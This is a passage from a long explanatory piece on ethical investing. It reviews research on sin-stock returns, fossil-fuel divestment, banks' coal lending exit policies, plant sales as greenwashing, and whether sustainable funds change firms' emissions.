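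The extra return also goes to investors who don't object to the product. Those who exclude it forgo that return, though the cost is small. An investor who avoids an industry that makes up 2.5% of the market and returns 2.5 percentage points a year more than the rest gives up about six basis points a year, or about $600 on a $1 million portfolio.

Much longer records appear to show an even larger reward for owning sin stocks. *Sector Exclusion* (Atta-Darkua and Dimson, 2018) used industry returns going back to 1900 that Dimson, Marsh and Staunton had compiled.

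| Investment | Value at the end of 2017 of $1 or £1 invested in 1900 | Return per year |
|---|---|---|
| US tobacco (best of 15 industries) | over $9.4 million | 14.6% |
| US market | $47,661 | 9.6% |
| US coal (worst) | $1,612 | 6.5% |
| UK alcoholic drinks (best of 11 industries) | £403,234 | 11.6% |
| UK market | £40,838 | 9.4% |
| UK engineering (worst) | £3,388 | 7.1% |

Tobacco came first, but some industry had to, and coal, which many ethical investors now avoid, came last. Much of tobacco's record also dates from before many people thought it wrong to own the shares. Hong and Kacperczyk count tobacco as a sin stock only from 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

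According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there a price to having principles?* (2015), Dimson and his co-authors reported that industries and countries some people consider unethical had tended to outperform. In their wider comparison, Atta-Darkua and Dimson found no general reward or penalty for excluding an industry. Over periods of 10 to 30 years, the typical effect was close to zero, with gains and losses about equally common. *Exclusionary screening*, an article by Dimson and co-authors, similarly concludes that long-lasting exclusions have had a small effect on average, even though divestment may push prices down.

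### Other reasons for the high returns

Even where shunned shares earned more, exclusion may not be the reason. Tobacco companies faced enormous lawsuits until they reached a settlement with US states in 1997, and investors want a higher return for bearing that kind of risk. If the lawsuits cost less than investors had feared, past returns were partly luck and overstate the return the companies had to offer to raise money. Hong and Kacperczyk think that shunning and lawsuit risk together raise returns, because a company with fewer willing owners has fewer people to share the risk.

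Salaber's *Religion and Returns in Europe* offers some support for the idea that social norms matter. It found that religion had a significant effect on the share prices of tobacco and alcohol companies across 12 European countries. Earlier work by Salaber, summarized in Blitz and Fabozzi's *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), found that investors in Protestant countries wanted a larger premium to own such shares, and that sin stocks did better where the risk of lawsuits was higher. The explanations based on social norms and legal risk may therefore both be partly right.

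Blitz and Fabozzi think the premium comes from high profitability and slow expansion rather than from sin itself. Shares in companies with either trait have tended to earn more whatever the industry, and many sin companies have both. In US data from 1963 to 2016, alcohol, tobacco and weapons shares earned 47 basis points a month more than their market risk would predict. Once Blitz and Fabozzi adjusted for profitability and investment, the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. They got similar results for Europe and for the world as a whole. In Japan, there was no significant premium even before these adjustments.

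This is a serious challenge, but the adjustment may remove too much. If exclusion makes capital expensive, the affected companies will expand more slowly. Slow expansion is one of the things Blitz and Fabozzi adjust for, so their results could miss part of the effect of exclusion.

Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), in *Shunned Stocks and Market States*, used the original definition of sin stocks, which left out weapons, and found that the premium still existed. From 1963 to 2018, it was 43 basis points a month after adjusting for seven common influences on returns, and it was larger in the last decade than before. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers weighted companies. Hong and Kacperczyk weighted them equally, while Blitz and Fabozzi weighted them by market value. If the premium is mostly in small companies, both findings could be correct.

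Han and colleagues attribute the strong recent decade to the growth of ethical investing, but the timing doesn't quite fit. As more investors sell, the price falls, and anyone still holding the shares loses money. The higher return comes only after the price has settled at its lower level. Conversely, in *Divest*, a white paper from a sustainability center in Lausanne, Danthine and Hugard (2021) think growing demand for ESG funds has probably raised those funds' returns for now, and they expect lower returns when the growth ends.

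The size of the premium is also hard to explain by exclusion alone. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that about 12% of professionally managed US money was subject to some kind of social screen in 2001. Blitz and Fabozzi's US sin industries made up 2.5% of the market on average. With those figures, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives a premium of at most about two basis points a year, even if sin stocks move independently of everything else. The measured premium is more than 100 times as large. Hong and Kacperczyk say their results match calibrations of the model by Heinkel and his co-authors, so economists' models give conflicting results here too. Either other investors are much less willing to buy sin stocks than the formula assumes, or most of the premium has another cause. The second seems more likely for the large tobacco companies, whose shares many kinds of funds can easily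 buy.

### Firms that enter and leave a social index

The index test by Berk and van Binsbergen, which found no detectable effect, avoids some of these problems by following the same firms over time. When FTSE changes its view of a firm's conduct, it adds the firm to its ethical index or removes it, and funds that follow the index, including the world's largest social index fund, must buy or sell its shares. The firm's industry stays the same, so the comparison is cleaner than one between tobacco and food companies.

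The result fits their prediction of 0.44 basis points, but it can't confirm a figure that small. If investors otherwise want a return of 8% and expect steady payments, an extra 0.44 basis points lowers the price of a $100 share by about 5.5 cents. If unrelated news moves a typical share by 1.5% a day, a one-day event study would need about 3,000 index changes to detect that drop. An effect of 10 basis points would lower the price by more than a dollar, and a few dozen index changes might be enough to detect it if investors learned of each change on a known day.

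The effect is even harder to detect in later returns. If 100 shares each vary by 25% a year for company-specific reasons, it takes about 25 years of data to detect a difference of one percentage point in their average return. So the index test is decent evidence against a large, sudden fall in price when a firm leaves the index, but weak evidence about small or gradual effects. It also covers only firms near the borderline, so it leaves out the tobacco companies that the index never admits, which are the ones ethical investors shun most consistently.

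### Public debate, law and recruitment

The writer Bill McKibben, whose group 350.org led the campaign against fossil fuels, set out to stigmatize the industry by casting it as a public enemy. Other environmentalists had argued for limits on carbon that applied to every industry.

The researchers Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used software to analyze 42,000 news articles about climate change published between 2011 and 2015, and they describe the results in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*. Divestment quickly became a common topic in news coverage around the world, and they conclude that it disrupted a polarized debate and changed its moral terms. They attribute this to the "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand makes other demands look moderate. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic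 action shifted the climate change debate* reports that marginal ideas became more mainstream, although only a handful of institutions had pledged to divest and fossil-fuel shares were unaffected.

The articles show that the debate changed while the campaign was growing, but not how much of the change the campaign caused. In the same years, hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York for action on climate change, and governments negotiated the Paris Agreement. Journalists may also have written about divestment because interest in the climate was already rising.

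Other research on the campaign has similar limits. *Impacts of the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement* (2018) relies on interviews to assess effects on finance, policy and public discourse. Interviewees can explain how they think the campaign worked, but they don't know what would have happened without it. Dordi, Krueger and Duff (2025), in *Framing divestment*, examined 3,474 news articles about universities over a decade. Their analysis shows how people argued about divestment, but not whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

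Survey experiments can test that more directly, because the researchers randomly choose who hears about the campaign. In experiments with national samples in the United States, India and South Africa, some people read a text or watched a video about institutions that had divested from fossil fuels. The researchers had predicted that these people would think worse of fossil-fuel companies and be more willing to support climate policies. The effects were either too small to matter or indistinguishable from zero.

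These experiments are the strongest causal evidence so far against the popular claim that divestment changes public opinion. But most people already have firm views on climate change, so new information may do little. Divestment might have more influence on an issue that people know less about. The experiments also tested only one brief exposure. A real campaign lasts for years and may matter most to the students, trustees and politicians who have to take a position on it.

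For tobacco, the order of events suggests that stigma led to exclusion at least as much as exclusion led to stigma. The Surgeon General's committee reported in 1964, Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965, and a ban on broadcast advertising followed in 1971, when funds such as Pax World were only just starting. Medical evidence had turned people against smoking before many large investors gave up tobacco shares. Later divestment may have helped to isolate the industry and make stricter laws easier to pass, but good measurements are lacking. Divestment is also claimed to make it harder for oil companies to recruit graduates. A company might have to pay more to attract good engineers, but nobody seems to have isolated divestment's effect.

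Stigma can also produce the wrong response. Danthine and Hugard point out that companies have reacted by greenwashing or trying to dilute the stigma. They also worry that a company short of money will put off cleaner technology, since some of the largest American filers of green patents are fossil-fuel companies.

### What defenders of divestment can reply

A defender of divestment can accept nearly all of these results and still reject the conclusion that divestment does nothing. One reason is that the price effect would grow if more investors took part. In *Sustainable Investing*, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024) put Berk and van Binsbergen's favored inputs into their own model and got almost the same answer, 0.49 basis points. In that model, the effect would be 24 basis points if divesting investors held half of all wealth. The paper also shows that the amount of money in ESG funds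 can be a poor guide to the pressure on prices. If every investor disliked polluters equally, nobody would need a special fund, but the price of polluters' shares would be at its lowest.

That argument has a weakness, because 24 basis points is a modest penalty and investors holding half of all wealth would be an enormous coalition. The political argument is better. A campaign can help change the law without moving any share price, and one such law could matter more than any plausible change in the cost of capital. Large institutions that give up a profitable investment also show that they take the issue seriously, which may make it easier for politicians to act. Nobody has shown that this happened with fossil fuels, but the existing studies couldn't have ruled it out.

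This defense works much better for a public campaign than for a fund that quietly sells its shares. Danthine and Hugard argue that investors must announce what they are doing and move a great deal of money before either stigma or the share price is likely to affect a company. An unannounced internal policy will probably have little effect.

They expect more from exclusion when it denies new money to small and young firms, which Kölbel and colleagues found are most often short of it. Larger companies can borrow instead. Hong and Kacperczyk found that sin companies rely more on debt than similar companies do, and they think one reason is that lenders attract less public attention than shareholders. An investor who refuses to own tobacco shares but keeps buying tobacco bonds may be helping the companies get around the boycott.

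## Exclusion by lenders: when banks stopped financing coal

Banks can refuse to lend to fossil fuel companies, and they have refused coal most often. A coal mine or power station costs a lot to build and takes decades to pay back the money. Coal companies raise much of that money by borrowing from banks or selling bonds through them. In 2020, Kevin Ball, the finance chief of the miner Whitehaven Coal, said its banking relationships were strong, but in 2023 he called it "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

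Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, tested whether banks' coal policies made it harder for coal companies to borrow, and whether power stations closed as a result. They collected 126 policy statements that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. The banks with policies had previously supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt. For comparison, Berk and van Binsbergen assumed that ethical shareholders hold 2% of wealth.

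### How strict the policies were

Few banks stopped all coal lending at once. Most ruled out some loans, allowed others and tightened the rules over time. Green and Vallee therefore rewrote each policy as a logical rule and applied it to 14 imaginary loans, such as one for a new power station or one for a mining company's general use. They measured the strength of a policy in a given year as the share of those loans it ruled out.

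At its strictest, the Japanese bank MUFG's policy scores 0.14 (two loans out of 14). From 2020, MUFG refused to finance new coal power stations but allowed for exceptions. Barclays scores 0.93 (13 out of 14). From 2019, it refused project loans for new or expanded coal mines and power stations. From 2020, it also refused any finance to companies that earned more than half their revenue from thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. That limit was due to fall to 30% in 2025 and 10% in 2030.

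| Imaginary loan to an existing customer | Share of policies ruling it out in 2020 | Share at their strictest |
|---|---|---|
| New coal power station | 69% | 93% |
| Expansion of a coal power station | 46% | 69% |
| New coal mine | 30% | 43% |
| General loan, power company with at least 20% of revenue from coal | 19% | 34% |
| General loan, mining company with at least 20% of revenue from coal | 15% | 30% |

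Banks were much more willing to refuse financing for unbuilt power stations than to drop existing customers, but they did cut back on coal. In Green and Vallee's January 2024 draft, a policy one standard deviation stricter (a typical gap between banks) was associated with a 19 to 24% larger fall in coal financing after 2015. The tables in their September 2024 slides imply 12 to 17%.

Many of these policies aren't exclusion in the strict sense. A company can get back under Barclays' limit by shrinking its coal business, and 30% of the policies take into account whether a borrower plans to move away from coal. Green and Vallee's results therefore partly reflect an offer to take companies back if they change, and the same kind of offer produced all the reform in the model by Heinkel and his co-authors.

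### Separating the policies from coal's decline

Coal lending might have fallen after the banks' announcements even if their policies had no effect. Wells Fargo noted in its policy that coal's share of American electricity fell from 50% in 2005 to 30% in 2017, and companies that aren't building don't need construction loans. A bank might also find it easy to announce that it is leaving coal once its coal customers have stopped borrowing.

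Green and Vallee first compared how much different banks lent to the same company in the same year. Companies borrowed less from the banks with strict policies than from their other banks. This suggests that the banks caused the difference, because a company that needs less money should borrow less from all its banks.

But a company that loses one lender may find another, so Green and Vallee also needed to know whether it ended up with less money overall. For this they used older banking relationships. They calculated each company's exposure to the policies by taking each of its banks, multiplying

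share of the company's 2009–2013 borrowing × strength of the bank's policy this year,

and adding up the results.

Two hypothetical coal companies, Elm and Fir, are similar in size and operate in the same country. Between 2009 and 2013, Elm got 60% of its debt from a bank whose coal policy later scored 0.9, and the rest from banks that never adopted one, so its exposure is 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9). Fir got only 10% of its debt from the first bank, so its exposure is 0.09. Both companies chose their banks before the policy existed. A fall in demand for coal, or a new national carbon rule, should affect them about equally. If Elm's borrowing falls further than Fir's, the bank's policy is the likely reason.

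Green and Vallee made this kind of comparison for 486 companies, which together produce about 75% of the world's coal. In the January 2024 draft, one standard deviation more exposure reduced a company's annual debt issuance by about 20%. In the September slides, the main result is about 15%, but comparing companies of similar size in the same country, as the draft did, still gives about 18%.

These percentages are approximate because most of the effect comes from years in which companies borrowed nothing, which is hard to express as a percentage fall. A company with one standard deviation more exposure was 3.2 percentage points less likely to issue any debt in a given year. When exposed companies did borrow, the amounts weren't detectably smaller.

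In their draft, Green and Vallee found that small companies and those most dependent on coal lost about a third of their annual borrowing. The effect on large companies was too small to distinguish from zero. The same was true of power companies, even though the policies target power stations more than mines. Green and Vallee think this is because a power company can borrow to build something other than a coal plant, which many of the policies allow.

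One possible flaw is that Elm's bank may have had customers with worse prospects, in ways that size and country don't capture. Green and Vallee found no sign of this, since companies that later had high exposure weren't cutting their borrowing before the policies began. But the estimate depends largely on a few banks. The Dutch bank ING accounts for 37% of the statistical weight, and ten banks for 88%, so anything unusual about ING's coal customers would affect the estimate a good deal.

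### Whether other lenders stepped in

When banks left the miner CONSOL Energy's credit line, it replaced about half of the money it lost. CONSOL had a $400 million revolving credit line, which a company can draw on, repay and draw on again. When it extended the line, nine banks that had committed about $280 million dropped out, including Citibank, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. Four other banks increased their commitments and five new ones joined, which added about $140 million and brought the line to $260 million.

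Across all the companies, Green and Vallee found no detectable increase in borrowing from banks without coal policies, or in sales of new shares. They think changing banks is hard because a new lender has to learn what the old one already knows about the company. But their data on how much each bank contributes to a loan are rough, so Green and Vallee could have missed cases like CONSOL's, where some existing lenders contributed more. The September slides show a slight rise in borrowing from nonbank lenders.

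Some loans never appear in the public databases, so coal companies could have replaced more of their lost bank loans than the recorded data show. Green and Vallee checked the filings of 38 listed American coal companies and found 41 missing transactions, worth only about 1.4% of the total. Exposed companies' long-term debt also fell, which would be surprising if they had simply replaced their bank loans with private ones. Unlisted companies and companies in other countries may have more hidden borrowing.

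### Closures and emissions

Green and Vallee then looked at about 4,100 coal-fired generating units. Before 2015, exposure to the policies didn't predict which ones would close. From 2015, a unit whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in any given year. If 20 units in 1,000 would normally close in a year, about 28 would close at the higher rate.

Emissions data were also available for 396 power stations in the United States, the European Union and Australia. One standard deviation more exposure to the policies reduced a station's annual emissions by about 8.5% of their 2014 level. Part of the reduction came from stations that stayed open. The September slides show no detectable change in carbon intensity, so these stations probably ran less rather than more cleanly. In Kölbel and colleagues' terms, the policies reduced activity (A) and left harm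 per unit (q) about the same.

The plant data have a weakness, because they match each unit to its owner as of about 2022. If an exposed company had sold its best power stations and kept those that were about to close, its remaining stations would close sooner than other companies', even if the banks' policies did not change the total number of closures.

Green and Vallee estimated the worldwide effect by calculating how long coal plants would have kept running without the policies. In the draft, they concluded that the policies had prevented about one gigaton (a billion metric tons) of greenhouse gas emissions. They suggested halving that figure to account for emissions from whatever replaced the coal power, which it left out. The abstract of the 2025 published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigaton. It refers to emissions from "energy production" instead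 of coal emissions, so the new figure probably accounts for replacement power. By the draft's figures for cars, 0.62 gigaton is roughly the lifetime emissions of 12.5 million gasoline cars.

Even this estimate may be too high, because it compares more exposed plants with less exposed ones. If a less exposed coal plant in the same country runs for longer to replace the lost output, the difference between the two groups grows by more than total emissions fall.

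The policies are also small relative to the problem. In the draft, Green and Vallee estimated that existing policies would achieve about 12% of the cut in coal-power emissions needed by 2050 to keep warming below 2°C, before allowing for replacement power. The World Resources Institute's *Unloading Coal Exposure* reports that around 70% of the world's 100 largest commercial banks have committed to leaving coal, but most start by refusing to finance new projects. Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow* (2025) reports that commercial banks provided over $385 billion to the coal industry in three years, and that this financing was rising again.

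### Lending policies that changed little

Earlier coal policies had much less effect. According to BankTrack, which campaigns on bank lending, Bank of America published the first bank policy limiting financing of mountaintop removal in December 2008. In this kind of mining, miners blow the top off a mountain to reach a thin seam of coal. Citi, Credit Suisse, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had followed by July 2010. BankTrack credited all six banks with clear moves away from companies that focus on mountaintop removal.

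Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023), in *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, reached a less favorable conclusion from loans made by the 80 largest coal lenders between 2000 and 2020. On average, the policies didn't meaningfully change how often banks lent to these miners, how much they lent or on what terms. Mountaintop production didn't fall either. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks operating in the affected states were more likely to cut back. In the abstract, the researchers interpret this as a sign that banks adopted the policies under pressure and to look greener.

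Loose wording may have made this easier. Wells Fargo's policy, for example, ruled out credit to coal producers "engaged primarily" in mountaintop removal, so a company with enough other kinds of mines could still borrow.

In another case, the banks did cut lending, but it made little difference to the borrowers. In 2013, the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop customers in industries prone to fraud and money laundering. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, studied the effects using bank supervisors' loan records. The targeted banks lent less to these firms and ended relationships, but most of the firms replaced all of the lost credit at other banks on similar terms. Overall, the firms' performance and investment didn't change.

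Operation Choke Point ended in 2017. *When Washington tried to starve industries of loans—and failed* (University of Rochester, 2025) reports that the researchers believe such restrictions won't work unless they are broad and coordinated. Green and Vallee similarly note that Choke Point covered few banks, whereas banks that supplied most of coal's debt adopted exclusion policies. The firms Choke Point targeted may also have been easier for a new bank to take on than a company that wants to build a power station.

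General climate pledges by banks have a weak record too. Green and Vallee cite a 2023 study by Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, who found that banks with broad climate commitments didn't divest more than other banks. They also cite Kacperczyk and Peydró, who studied banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, a program for setting emissions targets. Those banks changed their lending, partly by giving more credit to green firms, but polluting firms' emissions didn't fall. In Green and Vallee's own data, borrowing from banks in that initiative had no detectable effect on coal companies' debt, while exposure to banks' specific coal policies still had one.

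### Selling the plant instead of cleaning it

A company under pressure can also sell the plant that people object to. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020, using the reports of toxic releases that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Pollution at the plants that were sold followed the same trend as pollution at plants that weren't. Sellers might still have cleaned up the plants they kept, or buyers might have cut pollution elsewhere, so the researchers also added up the pollution from all the plants that buyers and sellers owned, and the total didn't fall.

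The sellers still looked greener. In their summary of the article, Duchin and colleagues report that sellers' environmental ratings rose by 160% on average and their overall ESG ratings by 103%. Those percentages may make the gains sound larger than they were, because in an earlier draft they described the gains as about a quarter of a standard deviation. The chance of an EPA enforcement action against the seller also fell by roughly five percentage points, from an average of about 7%.

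Buyers faced less pressure than sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many already supplied the seller, bought from it or ran a joint venture with it. In *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu explains that a firm still needs the plant's output, so it sells the plant to "a friend" and buys the output back.

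When environmental pressure rose by one standard deviation, firms became 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but also 9 to 31% more likely to close one or try harder to reduce its pollution. Investors and lenders often can't tell these responses apart. After a sale, a best-in-class fund that relies on ratings might buy more of the seller's shares, and a bank with a revenue limit like Barclays' might lend to the seller again, even though pollution hasn't changed.

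Sales of coal plants may be less of a problem in the United States. Green and Vallee cite Andonov and Rauh, who found that private, institutional and foreign owners held only 11% of the country's coal power capacity. The figure doesn't cover mines or other countries.

### When exclusion is likely to work

Green and Vallee expect exclusion to work best against firms that do a lot of harm, depend on outside money and can't easily replace their lenders. They also want policies to be precise and easy to verify. Where changing lenders is hard enough, they think a fairly small group of lenders can have an effect, whereas a share boycott needs a very large group of investors.

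The failed cases suggest further conditions. We don't know how much each one matters, because researchers haven't tested them separately and the coal policies differed from Choke Point in several ways.

| Condition for effective exclusion | Evidence from lending |
|---|---|
| 1. The firm needs outside money to continue or grow. | Coal mines and power stations depend on long-term debt. |
| 2. Those who leave supplied much of that money. | Banks with coal policies had supplied about 60% of coal debt. Choke Point covered few banks. |
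| 3. Replacing them is slow or expensive. | CONSOL replaced half of its lost credit. Most Choke Point firms replaced all of it. |
| 4. The policy names specific activities, and outsiders can check it. | Specific coal policies reduced borrowing. Broad climate pledges had little or no effect on polluters. |
| 5. Those who adopt the policy follow it. | Banks with mountaintop-removal policies, on average, kept lending. |
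| 6. The firm can't pass the activity to an owner under less pressure. | Pollution didn't fall after 888 plant sales. |
| 7. Whatever replaces the firm's output does less harm. | Coal power causes nearly twice the emissions of average power generation. |

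## Backing sector leaders: what firms did when investors favoured them

When banks pulled out of coal, power stations closed or ran less, but the ones that stayed open didn't run more cleanly. Investors who favour the best firms in an industry want cleaner production. Whether they can get it depends partly on how firms respond when financing becomes cheaper or more expensive.

### Expensive money can make dirty firms dirtier

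In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured how a firm's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes, which they call "impact elasticity". They measured impact by greenhouse gas emissions per million dollars of revenue. They found that brown firms get dirtier when their financing costs rise, while green firms barely change when theirs fall.

Hartzmark and Shue's October 2024 draft compares the insurer Travelers, which emitted about 33,000 tons of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a supplier of cement and other building materials, which emitted about 5.1 million. If cheaper financing helped Travelers cut its emissions to zero, the saving would be less than 1% of Martin Marietta's emissions. Martin Marietta had paid for new production methods that cut its emissions per ton of cement by about 8% between 2016 and 2019, and it could give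 up those gains if it ran short of money.

Expensive money favors projects that pay quickly. Say Dogwood, the dirtiest firm in the invented oil sector, can afford one of two projects. More drilling would earn $10 million a year forever. Equipment to capture waste gas would earn only $5 million in the first year, but 4% more each year after that. The value today of either project is

first year's earnings ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate).

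If Dogwood's cost of capital is 8%, both projects are worth $125 million. At 9%, drilling is worth $111 million and the equipment $100 million, so Dogwood drills. At 7%, drilling is worth $143 million and the equipment $167 million, so it cleans up.

This works only for a firm that was close to undecided, but some real firms seem to be. In late 2023 the wind-farm developer Ørsted canceled two large projects off New Jersey, and the head of its US business blamed the rising cost of capital. The cost of capital affects an insurer's choice of projects in the same way as Dogwood's, but an insurer can't pollute much whichever project it picks.

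To see how common this is, Hartzmark and Shue used emissions data on US-listed companies from 2002 to 2020, more than 3,000 of them according to their post for PRI. Each year they sorted the companies into five groups by the previous year's emissions per dollar of revenue. The dirtiest fifth averaged about 1,309 tons per $1 million and the cleanest fifth about 5. Hartzmark and Shue then looked at what happened to emissions after a firm's finances improved or worsened for almost any reason, since changes caused by ethical investors alone would have been too few to study. These are some of the results in the 2024 draft:

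| What happened to the firm | Brown firms: change in tons per $1 million of revenue | Green firms |
|---|---|---|
| Its shares returned 10% | −8 | 0 |
| Other firms in its industry returned 10% | −13 | −1 |
| Its shares returned 10% (change in emissions over five years) | −21 | −1 |
| It had trouble covering its interest payments | +41 | −5 |
| Its share return was among the worst tenth | +74 | −4 |

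The second row matters because a firm's own cleanup might raise its share price but shouldn't much affect its rivals' share prices. The five-year row tests whether the effect is only temporary. An airline that loses passengers will fly half-empty planes for a while, so its emissions per dollar rise for a time even if it makes no dirtier choices. If this were the only cause, the effect should fade, but it grows.

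Measuring emissions against revenue is awkward, though. When the oil price falls, an oil company earns less per barrel, so its emissions per dollar rise even if each barrel is as dirty as before. Low oil prices also push down share prices across the industry and make interest harder to pay, sometimes for years. Some of the effect in the table could therefore come from oil prices.

Two other tests are less exposed to this problem. In one, Hartzmark and Shue estimated each firm's cost of capital from its share price and forecasts of its future cash. A rise of one percentage point in that cost went with 6.2 more tons of emissions per $1 million at brown firms. The other test looks at years when investors were unusually keen on dividends and bid up the shares of companies that paid them. In those years, brown firms with high dividends cut their emissions per $1 million by 43 tons more than other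 brown firms did. A change in the price of oil or cement would not easily explain that difference.

The effect is modest even at brown firms. An extra 6.2 tons is less than 0.5% of what the average brown firm emits per $1 million.

### Two imaginary firms

Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, reports that the July 2026 version applies such estimates to two imaginary firms, each with annual sales of $35 billion. The brown firm emits 1,309 tons per $1 million of sales and the green firm emits 5. Ethical investors make the brown firm's capital one percentage point more expensive than the green firm's. Total emissions rise by 83,720 tons if the firms are in different industries, but fall by 18,326 tons if they compete in the same industry.

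The formula from Kölbel and colleagues, which splits impact into activity and harm per unit, reproduces the first figure:

- The brown firm gets dirtier by 5 tons per $1 million. On $35 billion of sales, that adds 175,000 tons.
- It also loses 0.2% of its sales, or $70 million, which saves 91,630 tons.
- The green firm gains those sales, which adds 350 tons.

Sales fall so little because software is no use to someone who needs cement. Within an industry, customers can switch to a cleaner cement maker, so the brown firm loses more business. With the other inputs unchanged, the result depends on how much:

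| Sales that move to the green firm | Added by dirtier production | Saved by the switch | Net change in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million (0.2%) | 175,000 | 91,280 | +83,720 |
| $134 million (0.38%) | 175,000 | 175,000 | 0 |
| $148 million (0.42%) | 175,000 | 193,326 | −18,326 |

A small change in the assumptions would reverse the fall in emissions in the last row. If the brown firm's emissions rose by 6.2 tons per $1 million of sales instead of 5, total emissions would rise by about 24,000 tons. No real cement maker is likely to be as clean as the imaginary green firm, either. If the cleaner competitor emitted 800 tons per $1 million of sales, more than about $344 million of sales would have to move to it for total emissions to fall. That is only 1% of the brown firm's sales, so it could happen, but the calculation doesn't show that it would.

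Both changes are also tiny next to the brown firm's 45.8 million tons a year, and both assume a gap of one percentage point in the cost of capital. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) found a gap of about that size after 2016 between brown and green firms' perceived cost of capital. If the gap is instead 0.44 basis points, as Berk and van Binsbergen estimate, the rise of 83,720 tons shrinks to under 400.

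Hartzmark and Shue have become more cautious. In their December 2023 draft, they wrote that moving money from brown to green firms would be counterproductive for investors who want firms to become greener. By October 2024, they said that the strategy has a counterproductive effect, which other effects might outweigh. They also accept that a big enough rise in the cost of capital would shrink a brown industry and its emissions, which is what some investors who exclude such firms want. Coal may be an example, since a bank that refuses a loan does more than slightly raise the cost of capital.

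### What sustainable funds hold

Those calculations leave out the main attraction of best-in-class investing, which is the promise to reward firms that improve. So Hartzmark and Shue also checked whether sustainable funds had rewarded such firms, and found that the funds mostly hadn't.

The funds favored firms that cut their emissions by a large percentage. But an average green firm that eliminates its emissions saves 5 tons per $1 million of revenue, while an average brown firm saves 13 tons by cutting 1%. Worse, the funds invested more in green firms that made a given percentage cut, but not in brown firms that made the same cut.

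Sustainable funds also did not back the leaders of dirty industries. They held insurers at more than twice their market weight, but crop producers at a quarter of theirs and livestock producers at 7% of theirs. Even the cleanest fifth of firms in high-emission industries were held below their market weight. One reason is that many funds adjust for very broad sectors. MSCI's sustainable indexes use 11, and one, consumer staples, includes both farming and drugstores, so a fund can call itself best-in-class within that sector while owning drugstores instead of cleaner farms.

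The data cover US holdings and end in 2020, so funds may have changed since. But the data suggest the strategy that does best in the models was rare in practice.

### Investors who bought firms in transition

In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) give a more hopeful account. They studied 9,130 listed companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022, and separated the companies' aspirations (policies, targets and reports) from their performance (emissions, injuries and scandals).

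The researchers didn't want to decide how many injuries equal a ton of carbon, so they counted one company as beating another in its industry only if it did at least as well on every relevant measure and better on at least one. A company's score was its wins minus its losses. The scores passed a sensible check, since American manufacturers with more toxic releases and more environmental fines scored lower.

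Bams and van der Kroft then looked at the share of each company owned by institutions that had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment. Among companies "in transition", a rise of one standard deviation in that share (about 12.5 percentage points) was associated with a cost of equity 27.3 basis points lower, compared with an average of about 7.2%. Neither companies that were already sustainable nor laggards with no plans to improve saw this benefit.

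The companies in transition also later set more ambitious goals and received about 7% more patents for technology that limits climate change. Companies with higher aspirations tended to perform better later, although emissions targets took about three times as long to meet as green investment goals.

This evidence calls for caution. The "in transition" category is broad, covering 74% of the sample, including every company in the middle of its industry on performance. The 27.3 basis points is an average of three measures, one of which showed no significant effect, and that measure comes from the same method Hartzmark and Shue prefer. The results are also only associations, since signatories choose what to buy and may choose companies whose prospects are already improving. Bams and van der Kroft used earlier ownership to predict later costs, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out.

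The companies also grew about two percentage points a year faster. After five years, such a company would be about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been, and would need to cut its harm per dollar by about 9% to avoid doing more harm overall. Edmans and colleagues' model has the same trade-off.

### A test using star ratings

Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, found that American funds that describe themselves as socially responsible pick companies with better conduct but do not improve those companies' conduct. They used 18 measures of conduct, including pollution, workplace injuries and employees' reviews of their employers.

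These funds did select cleaner companies. Companies with one standard deviation more ownership by the funds released roughly half as much pollution per dollar of sales. But the funds bought companies that were already among the best behaved, and did not reward companies that improved but still fell short of that group.

Heath and colleagues used Morningstar's star ratings of funds to test whether the funds changed anything. Two funds may have almost identical records, but one just makes the cutoff for an extra star while the other just misses. Investors put more money into the first, which then has more to spend on shares. Because the two funds are so similar, the companies they own should be otherwise similar, and any later difference between those companies is probably due to the money.

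The researchers found no significant change in firms' pollution, pollution-control spending, employee satisfaction or board diversity, even two or three years later. They also checked that their test could have detected a meaningful change.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the associations in Bams and van der Kroft's study, but it tests weaker investor pressure. Socially responsible funds owned 0.27% of the average company, while signatories of the Principles owned about 15%. In the earlier example, an investor had to promise to buy half of Cedar to get it to reform. Three years may also be too short for a company to replace its equipment. So we can learn a lot from the result about ordinary sustainable funds, but much less about what a large group of investors could achieve by all rewarding the same improvement.

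### When ratings pick the wrong leader

Most best-in-class investors rely on ratings to identify the best companies. Bams and van der Kroft compared their own scores for companies' aspirations and performance with ratings from MSCI, FTSE, S&P and Sustainalytics. All four agencies gave higher ratings to companies with higher aspirations. Performance made no difference to the ratings at two agencies, and the other two gave slightly lower ratings to better performers.

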